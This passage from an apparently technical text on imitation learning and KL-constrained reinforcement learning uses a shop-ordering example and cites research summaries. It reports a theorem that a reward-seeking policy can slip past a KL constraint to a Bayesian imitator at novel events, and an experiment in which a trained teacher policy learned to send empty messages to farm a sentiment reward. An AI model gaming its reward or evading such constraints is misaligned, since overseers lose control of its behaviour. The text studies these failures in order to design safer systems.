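In the navigation and RAD experiments, though, only the starting position is unfamiliar, and the vehicle or robot can travel from there to places it knows. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses mediocre demonstrations to teach a robot to return from unfamiliar starts to states that experts visited. These are good results for inputs that the policy's actions can change, but they don't cover demand that stays at 300 units whatever the shop orders.

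More variety can also make a clone worse. In Sun and Song's experiments, adding all the runs of half-trained policies to the expert demonstrations lowered the success rate on every task. On Libero-10, it fell from 65% to 50%. The extra runs helped when the researchers kept only the successful ones, or used them to learn how the environment behaves instead of how to act. A developer who pools the logs of ten thousand shops has the same problem, because the log of a surge is useful for imitation only if the manager handled it well.

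More varied data still helps when the inputs missing from the dataset have already occurred elsewhere. If pooling data cuts the share of weeks that the policy can't handle from 2% to 0.5%, the surge loss falls to 0.25 thousand a week and the λ = 1 policy is worth having again. The policy's value depends on the frequency of the remaining unfamiliar inputs multiplied by their cost. It isn't enough for most inputs to be familiar, since the shop in the example lost money even though 98% of its weeks were familiar.

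Showing that the remaining share is small enough takes years of data. To be 95% confident that costly surges occur in fewer than 1.2% of weeks, the owner needs about 250 independent weeks without one, or nearly five years. That figure assumes conditions stay the same throughout, which is the assumption in doubt. Pooling data from several shops gives more weeks, but they aren't fully independent, because a national shortage affects all the shops at once.

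Varied training records help least when they are all outdated. Ten thousand logs from before a change in the law all contain the old answer, and their consistency makes the clone more confident in it.

### What past behaviour can predict about a new setting

If data can't cover every situation, the owner might hope to predict the policy's behaviour in a new one from its record. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much an observer can infer from such a record. They assume a competent agent, which understands the effects of its decisions in the original setting and chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not its internal model.

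Their example is a medical program that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Five types of patient are equally common, but the observer can't tell them apart. In the original setting, types 1 and 4 have a certain level of blood pressure and the others don't. Now suppose every patient starts taking a second drug that puts their blood pressure at that level. The program might hold either of two models of what happens next, shown here with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one:

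| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of good outcomes | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about types 1 and 4, the only types anyone has seen with this blood pressure, and about all five types without the second drug. So both fit the records perfectly, but a program with model A will choose treatment 1 and one with model B will choose treatment 0. More records from the original setting can't reveal which model the program has.

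The theorem states when an observer can exclude a decision. Let z be the new condition and Y = 1 a good outcome, and suppose the agent has no further information about the case. The observer can exclude decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) − 1 > 0

Both probabilities come from the original setting. The first is the chance that condition z and a good outcome occur together under d, and the second is the chance that z and a bad outcome occur together under d*. In the medical example, the test for excluding treatment 0 gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the test for excluding treatment 1 gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Neither is positive, so the program might choose either treatment.

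If the decision doesn't affect z, the formula's result can be positive only if z held in more than half of the cases, because neither probability can exceed the share of cases in which z held. For a condition present in 2% of the shop's weeks, the result is at most 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. When the observer knows that something will change but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be excluded, whatever the records contain.

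Information about the new setting helps, but not always enough. In another example, the program moves to older patients, 90% of whom have the blood pressure level that 40% of the earlier patients had, and knowing this figure still doesn't rule out either treatment. Records from several settings also narrow the range, particularly if the settings differ in the variable that will change, which supports the case for varied data. Relaxing the assumption that the agent is competent widens the range. If the agent may have slightly misunderstood the original setting, the two results in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

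The theorem applies most directly to a reward-seeking policy under a weak constraint. It doesn't describe a clone, which doesn't select actions by their expected reward. But a clone's behaviour at new inputs is no easier to infer from the records, because it depends on how the network extrapolates.

An owner usually has more information than the observer in the theorem. Causal knowledge, such as knowing that orders don't affect demand, rules out some of the internal models the theorem allows. The owner can also enter a demand of 300 units into the policy and see what order it would place. This test shows the action but not its result, and it works only for surges that somebody has thought of.

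## What to do with inputs the records do not cover

In a demand surge, the shop's log has no order for the program to copy, and no order will bring demand back to a familiar level. The program can keep following the constrained policy, stop and place no order, ask a manager, or place a fixed order that the owner chose in advance.

With the earlier figures, the λ = 1 policy gains 0.59 thousand a week over the managers, but surges occur in 2% of weeks, and each costs 50 thousand more under the policy than under a manager. Suppose the fixed order comes from an emergency supplier and costs 20 thousand more than a manager's solution. If the program recognises every surge, the four choices compare as follows, in thousands a week.

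| Choice in a surge | Average cost of surges | Result compared with the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep following the policy | 1.0 | −0.41 |
| Stop and tell nobody | 1.0 | −0.41 |
| Ask a manager | 0 | +0.59 |
| Place the fixed order | 0.4 | +0.19 |

Stopping doesn't help here because the shop defaults on its contract whether it places no order or a bad one. Asking the manager is best, and the program doesn't have to recognise every surge. If we ignore the cost of the manager's time, the shop comes out ahead when the program refers at least 41% of surges to the manager.

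### Why the constraint weakens in new situations

Cohen and colleagues argue that holding the policy close to the clone with a KL constraint can offer little protection in a new situation, and that a more careful clone doesn't solve the problem. Their argument concerns a *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of many rules that the trusted person might be following, giving more weight to rules that predicted the recorded actions well.

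Suppose the imitator has two candidate rules for how the shop's managers order. Under rule A, they always order small, medium or large in the usual proportions. Under rule B, they do the same until weekly demand first passes 200 units, and then place a double order every week. Demand never passed 200 in the log, so both rules fit the log equally well. The imitator gives A more weight only because A is simpler. If B takes 20 more bits to describe than A, it gets 2^−20 of A's weight, or about one millionth.

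When the surge comes, the imitator gives a double order a probability of about one in a million, so a policy that places one incurs a divergence of 13.9 nats. The imitator then updates on that order as if a manager had placed it. Because rule A excludes double orders, the imitator now gives rule B a probability of 1, and later double orders add nothing to the divergence, however many the policy places. The λ = 1 policy accumulates about 13.9 nats in 41 ordinary weeks.

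A clone that predicts from current stock and demand alone would penalize the policy by 13.9 nats for every double order. The effect occurs only when the reference's predictions depend on earlier events, as a language model's do.

### The theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every computer program that could generate the person's actions and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^−n. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the utility that the policy maximises, E an event that has just happened for the first time, and v any target below the highest expected utility available. Then some policy has an expected utility above v, and its total divergence from the imitator is at most

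Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

where ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a constant for some standard code. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with an expected utility above v and follows it.
2. The addition takes at most Δ bits, so the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
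3. E had never happened before, so both programs gave every past action the same probability. The ratio of their weights is therefore unchanged.
4. Do the same for every program. When E happens, the programs that switch to the reward-seeking policy hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The divergence can't exceed Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The theorem as printed has a looser figure, 1.44Δ.)

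The last two terms of Δ come from v × ξ and the constant d. The search in step 1 uses v × ξ as the threshold for a good enough policy. Since v can be any value below the maximum, one can often choose it to make the product a simple number. The constant d covers the code for the search and for applying Bayes' rule.

Δ doesn't depend on how long the policy acts after the event. If Δ were 200 bits, the limit would be 139 nats, or only 0.014 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. Δ also doesn't depend on what the trusted people would have done. Even if they would certainly never place a double order, the records can't show this for a situation that never arose.

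More records help only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The proof uses dates as events. "Week one million" is a short description of a week that no log covers, and there are always later dates with equally short descriptions. A policy can imitate the clone until such a date and still have its whole divergence budget left.

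Heavy-tailed reward errors, discussed earlier, also allow harmful behaviour with only a small KL penalty, but in that case the cause is an enormous reward for a rare action. Here the reward can be bounded, and the penalty is small because the imitator is uncertain about the person.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens with an actual language model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

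The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. A weak penalty failed to restrain the policy once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats during training.

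With a limit of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many rewards in one conversation. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because once the conversation contained several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them. Ten nats were not enough for the policy to change the spacing or make every turn empty, but it moved towards the same behaviour.

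If a policy always does something that the reference does in only one conversation out of 22,026, its divergence from the reference is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations Mixtral was trained on would show a teacher repeatedly responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, their policy diverged more from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of that behaviour.

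GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the untrained base model better than the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat policy better than the 20-nat policy in 82.3% of pairs. It also picked the base model's transcript as more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat policy's in 96.0% of pairs.

Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the average divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat policy was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat policy more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a run, since a small average per token can hide a permanent change of behaviour.

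### How much this applies to current systems

Cohen and colleagues say the theorem's main limit is that it relies on Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. They defend this method as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so they expect the problem the theorem describes to become more relevant as learning systems improve. An ordinary clone may give an unfamiliar action more or less probability than the ideal imitator would, depending on how its network extrapolates.

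Cohen and colleagues also state that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem, because both Mixtral and the training process are too weak. It supports the claims that an imitator can leave room for simple behaviour that people would avoid, and that reward training can find it. But silence is simple in its own right, whereas the behaviour in the theorem is simple because a short program can describe it as "maximise the reward". The experiment also didn't vary how unfamiliar the conversation was, so it provides little evidence about new situations. With six trained policies on one task, it is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it does. In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, they likewise claim only that the results are plausibly relevant in practice.

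Even if the theorem holds, imitation may be as good a guide as reward in a new situation. A program that can predict which orders will make money in a surge can perhaps also predict what a sensible manager would order. But good results are often easier to recognise than good steps. People can tell that a chess game has been won even if none of them would have thought of the winning moves. So a reward may still make sense where past behaviour gives no guidance, and strict imitation would then rule out useful actions along with harmful ones.

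A developer could also check behaviour at more than one scale. Once a conversation has gone quiet, each further silent turn looks normal, but a summary such as "the teacher said nothing all lesson" looks unusual. This is only a suggestion so far, and a policy strange enough to be a problem might still have an ordinary-looking summary. A KL penalty measured against the real teachers would automatically account for how unusual the whole lesson was, but developers only have an imitation of them.

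### Stopping when equally good copies disagree

Before a program can stop, it has to detect that the records no longer determine what to do. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, do this by comparing policies that fit the records equally well. Suppose that, in the shop's log, demand passed 60 units in every December week and in no other week, and the managers placed large orders in exactly those weeks. One policy that fits the log places a large order whenever demand passes 60. Another does so whenever it is December. They agree on every recorded week, but if demand passes 60 in June, only the first places a large order, and the log can't show which is right.

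Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses two kinds of data. The original setting supplies runs with both inputs and actions. The new setting supplies *unlabelled* runs, which show the inputs that the same expert encountered but not what the expert did. In driving, for example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the steering commands. For an expert with a fixed rule, the algorithm works as follows:

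1. Keep every policy in the family that matches all the recorded actions.
2. Choose one of them to run.
3. Use the unlabelled runs to choose a small group of the others as *validators*.
4. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first input where any validator would act differently.

Using every remaining policy as a validator would make the program stop far too often, since a large family will contain some policy that disagrees at almost any new input. A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 20 policies from the same distribution, use 19 as validators and treat the other as the true expert. The chance that the expert disagrees with the running policy before any of the 19 validators does is at most 1 in 20. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some way of choosing validators does this well on average against every policy that fits the records.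 The real expert is one of those policies, so the validators usually stop the program before it departs from what the expert would do.

Goel and colleagues prove two guarantees. The program rarely stops in the original setting, and in the new setting it costs little more than the expert up to the point where it stops. With m labelled runs, n unlabelled runs, |Π| policies in the family and a chance δ that the guarantee fails, define

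Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) ln|Π| + ln(5/δ)

where η is a tolerance that the developer sets and ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. Apart from small computational errors, the guarantees are

chance of stopping in the original setting ≤ 2Z/m

extra cost before stopping in the new setting ≤ C × [η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n]

where C is the largest total cost of a run. The length of a run appears only through C and, if each step needs its own rule, through |Π|. An older method for single decisions, applied separately at each step, would need a number of runs that grows with the square of the length.

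The number of runs required is still large. With a million policies, δ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and 100,000 runs of each kind, the program stops in at most 3.9% of runs in the original setting, and its extra cost is at most 22% of C. The shop has only five runs of about 100 weeks, so the theorem gives it no useful guarantee. These are worst-case bounds, and a program may do much better.

When experts vary their choices, a single disagreement means little, so SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(p(a)q(a)), between the running policy's action probabilities and each validator's over the run. The program stops once the total for any validator passes a threshold. If each week the running policy orders small, medium and large with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a validator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total grows by 0.011 a week. With a threshold of 0.1, the program stops in the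 tenth week. The bounds still don't grow with the length of the run, but they improve more slowly with data. Halving both can take 32 times as many labelled runs and 16 times as many unlabelled ones, and researchers don't yet know an efficient way to choose the validators.

### What stopping requires and leaves out

Unlabelled runs are the hardest requirement for many deployers to meet. A company that plans to enter a new city can collect footage there first, but a shop facing an unexpected surge has no earlier surge to observe, with or without the manager's orders. The shop could still run several policies that fit its log and stop when they disagree, but without unlabelled runs the theorem doesn't show that those policies will disagree in time.

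SeqRejectron also assumes that the expert follows the same rule in both settings. In the earlier example of slower deliveries, stock and demand look normal, so the validators may all agree on the usual order. The guarantee compares the program with an expert who keeps using the old rule, so it can hold even if the shelves run empty.

The guarantees weaken if the true expert isn't in the policy family. Goel and colleagues measure the mismatch by the share of runs in which the best policy in the family departs from the expert at least once. The bounds then include a term of about the square root of that share, so a mismatch in 1% of runs adds about 10 percentage points to them, ignoring constants. A similar result covers footage from different drivers than those in the labelled runs.

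The basic guarantee doesn't count anything that happens after the program stops. This is reasonable if the program only suggests orders, which the shop can ignore, but less so if it stops after debiting one bank account and before crediting another. Goel and colleagues also analyse a handover, in which the expert takes control and the cost of the entire run counts. A low cost then means the program doesn't usually put the system in a state from which the expert can't recover. But this analysis applies only if an expert is available and takes over at once.

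The handover was tested on a simulated lunar lander. The training runs had no wind, while the new setting had a steady wind to the right and a stronger initial push. The test used 30 runs from each setting and three validators, and was repeated 20 times. As the threshold rose, handovers in still air fell steeply towards zero, while handovers in the wind fell much more gradually, so the program could distinguish the two settings at a suitable threshold. Adding validators made handovers more frequent, but the effect soon levelled off.

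The test chose validators using a quicker approximation of the proven method. It sampled policies that roughly fitted the training runs and picked those that disagreed most with the learner on the new runs. The results therefore show that the idea can work in a simple simulation, but they don't test the theorem.

### Asking the person being copied

DAgger, described earlier, asks an expert afterwards what the program should have done. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks before acting. It learns while it works, and its environment never resets. This setting fits the shop better than one that assumes many independent runs, because the shop can't replay a week in which it lost its supplier.

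The imitator keeps a weighted set of models of the person, as the Bayesian imitator does, but it doesn't average their predictions. It ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. With a smaller α, it selects more models. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

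Suppose two models of the manager remain plausible during the surge:

| Order | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Double | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask the manager | | | 0.6 |

A Bayesian imitator would assign some probability to the double order, which a reward-seeking policy could exploit. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because one plausible model does. The imitator would never query the demonstrator if the models agreed exactly.

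Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for a KL constraint. As long as the true model of the person is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The reward-seeking policy must also be able to decline to act, since there may be no action that satisfies the constraint.

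### How often it asks

Let w be the weight that the imitator gives the true model at the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays among those kept for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this 99%. They also bound how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| the number of possible actions, then

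expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, although it may never stop. For instance, a 1/√t probability of asking in week t satisfies a bound of this kind. The imitator would then ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 weeks and about 2,000 times in the first million.

For the shop, the bound is too large to predict how often the imitator will ask. With three order sizes, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it is about 7 × 10^19, so the imitator could ask every week for longer than the age of the universe without exceeding it. The bound grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w when α is set in proportion to w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

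Another theorem shows that if a harmful event is sufficiently unlikely when the person makes every decision, it stays unlikely when the imitator takes over. With the shop's numbers and a run of 100 weeks, though, the formula limits the event's probability under the imitator to less than 1 only if its probability under the manager is less than about e^(−90,000,000). The protection is much stronger for things the manager would never do, because the imitator won't do them either as long as the true model is among those kept.

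In a toy example, the imitator performs much better than the bounds suggest. It stands in for a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, such as having a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching these preferences.

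In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the employee an average of 487 times per simulation, and no client left. Only three in eight steps contain a request, so it queried the employee on about 4% of the steps where it had a choice to make. But the list of models was guaranteed to include a correct model of the employee, and the clients' tastes never changed.

### Why nobody can build the full version yet

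The guarantees require the true model of the person to be on the list. For a real manager, any list broad enough to plausibly include that model contains an enormous number of programs. Limiting the list to programs that run within a fixed time makes the imitator computable in principle. But there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and a useful model of a manager would probably need far more than 100 bits.

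The developer also has to set α below w without knowing w, which depends on which model is true. Having the manager place all the orders for a period can help, because the true model gains weight if many of the others soon make wrong predictions. This helps little if the other models differ from the manager only in rare situations, which are the ones that matter in a surge.

A practical substitute would be to train several clones and take the lowest probability that any of them gives each action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. Clones trained on the same log may all extrapolate to the same wrong order and give it a high probability, so the lowest probability would still be high. Cohen and colleagues have no experimental results for the pessimistic reference and hope that developers will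 try to build an approximation of it.

Like any tight constraint, the reference would also limit what a reward-seeking policy could achieve. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which inspired the imitator's cautious probabilities, describes an agent that pursues reward directly. The agent also asks a human mentor for help less and less often, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The paper gives only informal arguments that such an agent would significantly outperform some mentors, and predicts a modest improvement over a human one.

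Asking also helps only if the person has something useful to contribute, since all these guarantees compare the program with that person, not with the best possible decision. The shop's manager can look at the queue outside, which the program can't. But if ten thousand shops use the same program and a national shortage hits them all at once, their questions may arrive faster than anyone can answer them.

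### When no fixed action is safe

A fixed fallback avoids the wait for an answer. It works well when one action is acceptable in every situation that might trigger the fallback. A program that drafts orders for approval can leave the draft blank, and a slow warehouse robot can usually stand still. A chat assistant can often decline to answer, but not when the user needs to know what to do in a medical emergency.

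A car at speed may have no safe action left. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 72 km/h on ice has 40 metres to a stationary obstacle and needs 204 metres to stop. Full braking slows it only to about 65 km/h before it hits the obstacle. Steering around it doesn't work either, because even if the tyres use all their grip for steering, moving three metres to the side takes about 2.5 seconds, in which the car travels 49 metres. Handing over to a human driver who needs two seconds to react uses up the whole 40 metres.

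Goel and colleagues illustrate their approach with a car trained on dry roads that detects a blizzard and pulls over. But pulling over requires braking and steering on a surface the car has never driven on, and their basic guarantee no longer applies once the policy stops. Someone therefore has to design and test the manoeuvre for snow separately. On a motorway, stopping in the lane may be worse than continuing slowly, because the driver behind may not see the car in time.

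A fallback can also fail because the program can't tell which of two situations it is in. Suppose the till reports demand of 300 units. If the figure is right, the shop needs about 300. If the till is faulty and counts each sale six times, demand is still 50, and an order of 300 uses up the cash for wages. An order in between may be wrong in both cases. A manager could find out whether the till is right by looking at the shelves, so a short delay is worthwhile here.

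If a delay isn't possible, the deployer has to prepare a fallback in advance. A car that can see only 40 metres ahead could drive at 32 km/h all year so that it could stop in time even on ice, but this is slower than necessary on dry asphalt, where it can stop in time from about 84 km/h. Slowing down only at the first sign of unfamiliar conditions loses less time, but the car has to detect the ice while it still has room to slow down. The shop can make a similar trade by keeping some cash in reserve and an account open with a second supplier, which costs a little every week but gives the manager more options in a surge.

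## Testing a constrained policy before and after release

Before the λ = 1 policy places real orders, the owner needs to estimate what it would earn. The log records what happened when managers placed large orders in 10% of weeks, but the policy would do so in 40%. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from decisions another policy made. It matters most where a live trial is expensive or dangerous, so much of the evidence on it comes from hospitals.

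### Estimating a policy's value from old records

*Importance weighting* counts a recorded decision more heavily the more often the new policy would make it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of a recorded run as a product over all its decisions:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate is the average of w × R over the recorded runs, where R is the total reward of a run. The probability of a run also depends on how the environment responds to each action. But in Levine and colleagues' formula for this probability, the response terms are the same for every policy, so they cancel in the ratio. The shop therefore needs no model of demand, provided demand behaves as it did in the log. A common variant, *weighted importance sampling*, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the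 number of runs, which adds some bias but makes the estimate much steadier.

The λ = 1 policy, which maximises estimated profit minus a KL penalty, orders small, medium and large with probabilities 0.327, 0.270 and 0.403. Dividing by the managers' 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives weights of 0.545, 0.899 and 4.03. Suppose the owner set aside 100 weeks, with 60 small, 30 medium and 10 large orders, and the large orders earned nothing. The weighted average is then

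0.6 × 0.545 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.899 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4.03 × 0 = 0.73

thousand a week, which is the policy's true profit in that case.

The owner can instead train a *fitted value model* to predict the reward that follows each action under the new policy, then average its predictions over the actions the policy would take. This method uses every record and gives steady estimates, but any error in the model carries over into them. For example, if the model still values large orders at 3.0, the policy's estimated value is 1.94.

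A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model and uses the weights to correct it. For one decision it is the average over the log of

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + w (r − Q(s, a))

where the sum covers the possible actions and r is the recorded reward. In the set-aside weeks, each large order earned 3.0 less than the model predicted, so the correction is 0.1 × 4.03 × (−3.0), or −1.21, and the estimate falls from 1.94 to 0.73. With enough data, the result is right if either the weights or the model is right. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the correction still relies on importance weights, so it suffers too when only a few records carry most of the weight.

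### How much of the log still counts

The *effective sample size* measures how concentrated the weights are:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal, and 1 if one record has all the weight. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019), which used it as a routine check on a commercial system, describes it as the number of fully informative examples that the log provides about the new policy.

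For the shop's 100 weeks and the λ = 1 policy, the effective sample size is 100²/204.5, or about 49 weeks. When the outcome depends on ten independent decisions, the importance weights multiply, and the effective share of the sample falls from 0.489 to 0.489¹⁰, or about 0.0008.

| Policy | Weight on a large order | Share left, one decision | Share left, ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 | 1.38 | 98% | 84% |
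| λ = 1 | 4.03 | 49% | 1 part in 1,280 |
| λ = 0.5 | 7.94 | 16% | 1 part in 110 million |
| No constraint | 10 | 10% | 1 part in 10 billion |

A looser constraint makes the policy both riskier and harder to check. When logged data is reweighted to evaluate the policy, the effective share of the sample left after one decision is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the clone. Penalising that divergence therefore also keeps the policy testable.

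*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample should be at least 10% of the records. The λ = 1 policy meets this threshold for runs of three weeks but not four, while the λ = 5 policy meets it for runs of up to 129 weeks.

A small log can overstate the effective sample size. Ten years of records contain 52 ten-week runs, which the λ = 1 policy reduces to an effective 0.04 of a run, but the formula never gives less than 1. The 0.04 is so low mostly because of runs with about eight large orders in ten weeks. Managers who place a large order 10% of the time produce such a run about once in 2.7 million, so the log won't contain one, and the weights calculated from the log will vary less than they should.

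The owner can avoid some of this loss if the log records profit every week, because each week's profit then needs only the weights of the orders placed up to that point. If a week's profit depends only on that week's order, one weight is enough. Hospitals often can't do this, because the outcome that matters, whether the patient survives, comes after the last decision.

Even policies trained to be cautious can leave a very small effective sample for evaluation. In the stroke study, a policy trained by conservative Q-learning had an effective sample of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report 1.9 out of 500 for their learned policy, after capping nearly half of the individual ratios. They note that a value model can still be fitted to all the records. A fitted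 model can therefore produce a confident figure even when the weighted data provide almost no evidence for or against it.

### Errors that a large effective sample does not reveal

The weights divide by β, but the owner has only a clone of β, so errors in the clone change the weights. If the clone puts the probability of a large order at 0.07 instead of 0.10, the weight rises from 4.03 to 5.76. If large orders earn 3.0 thousand, their contribution to the estimate rises from 1.21 to 1.73 thousand. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) therefore estimates the value of the same sepsis policies under four different models of doctors' behaviour. It also proposes a clone built around typical past cases, so that an evaluator can trace where problems come from.

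Missing information is harder to deal with. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that the standard methods assume *no unmeasured confounding*: nothing outside the log influenced both the decision and its result. The unrecorded phone calls about festivals break this assumption. Suppose the managers placed large orders only in festival weeks, so the log shows large orders earning 3.0, but large orders would earn nothing in other weeks. Suppose also that small and medium orders earn the same all year. The λ = 1 policy has no information about festivals, so it would actually earn 0.85 thousand a week, against the managers' 1.35. Importance weighting, the fitted model and the doubly robust estimate would all give 1.94, and the effective sample would still be 49%.

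In the stroke study, the researchers treated disagreement between estimates as a warning. Their doubly robust and fitted estimates differed by 0.055, above the tolerance of 0.02, but by only 0.007 after they adjusted the reward for confounding. Disagreement is a good reason to stop, but agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates would also match perfectly for the festivals.

### Replaying recorded demand

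The shop has a better test than most hospitals do. Its orders don't affect demand, so the owner can run any ordering policy against the recorded sequence of demand. The test also needs a model of how stock responds, which for the shop is simple arithmetic.

Say the shop opened one week with 110 units, and customers wanted 50, 130 and 70 units over three weeks. A policy that orders 60 units every week opens those weeks with 110, 120 and 60. It sells 230 units and falls 20 short of demand. A policy that orders 90 opens with 110, 150 and 110, sells all 250 and has 40 left over. Replay doesn't use importance weights, so neither policy has to resemble the managers', and the λ = 0.5 policy is as easy to replay as the λ = 5 one.

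The owner should first replay the managers' own orders through the model. If the calculated stock doesn't match the recorded stock, the model is missing something, such as spoilage or late deliveries. A match doesn't show that the model is accurate for a double order that would overflow the stockroom.

Recorded sales are a poor substitute for demand here. If the managers had only 100 units in a week when customers wanted 130, replaying the recorded sales makes any stock above 100 look wasted, which biases the test towards the managers' habits. The owner needs a separate record of unmet demand, or should at least treat sales in weeks when the shelves were empty as a minimum estimate of demand. Choosing λ on earlier years and keeping a later year for the final replay also helps, because a policy will look too good on the demand history used to tune it.

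Replay can't show how the policy handles demand that never occurred. Even if the λ = 1 policy gained 59 thousand over 100 replayed weeks, the owner wouldn't know from that result how it would handle a surge to 300 units. The owner can insert an invented surge to see what the policy orders and when the shelves run out. Somebody then has to judge how often surges happen, how customers react to empty shelves and whether the shop defaults on a contract.

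Replaying recorded inputs also stops working once the policy's actions affect those inputs. A chat developer can replay users' opening messages but not their follow-ups, which depend on the answers. In a hospital, treatment doesn't affect which patients arrive, but it does affect their blood pressure, so a replay needs a model of how the patient responds.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that chooses doses of both every four hours. The policy sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and was trained on intensive-care records to maximise survival at 90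 days. On average it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. The paper reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than the doctors'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy's recommendations.

The same researchers gave the policy a form of support constraint. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they explain that they allowed only treatments that doctors had chosen relatively often. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. This constraint is loose for testing, because if a policy always picks a treatment that doctors chose 5% of the time, only about one run in 3.2 million matches it for five decisions in a row. The average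 patient's record contained about 14 decisions.

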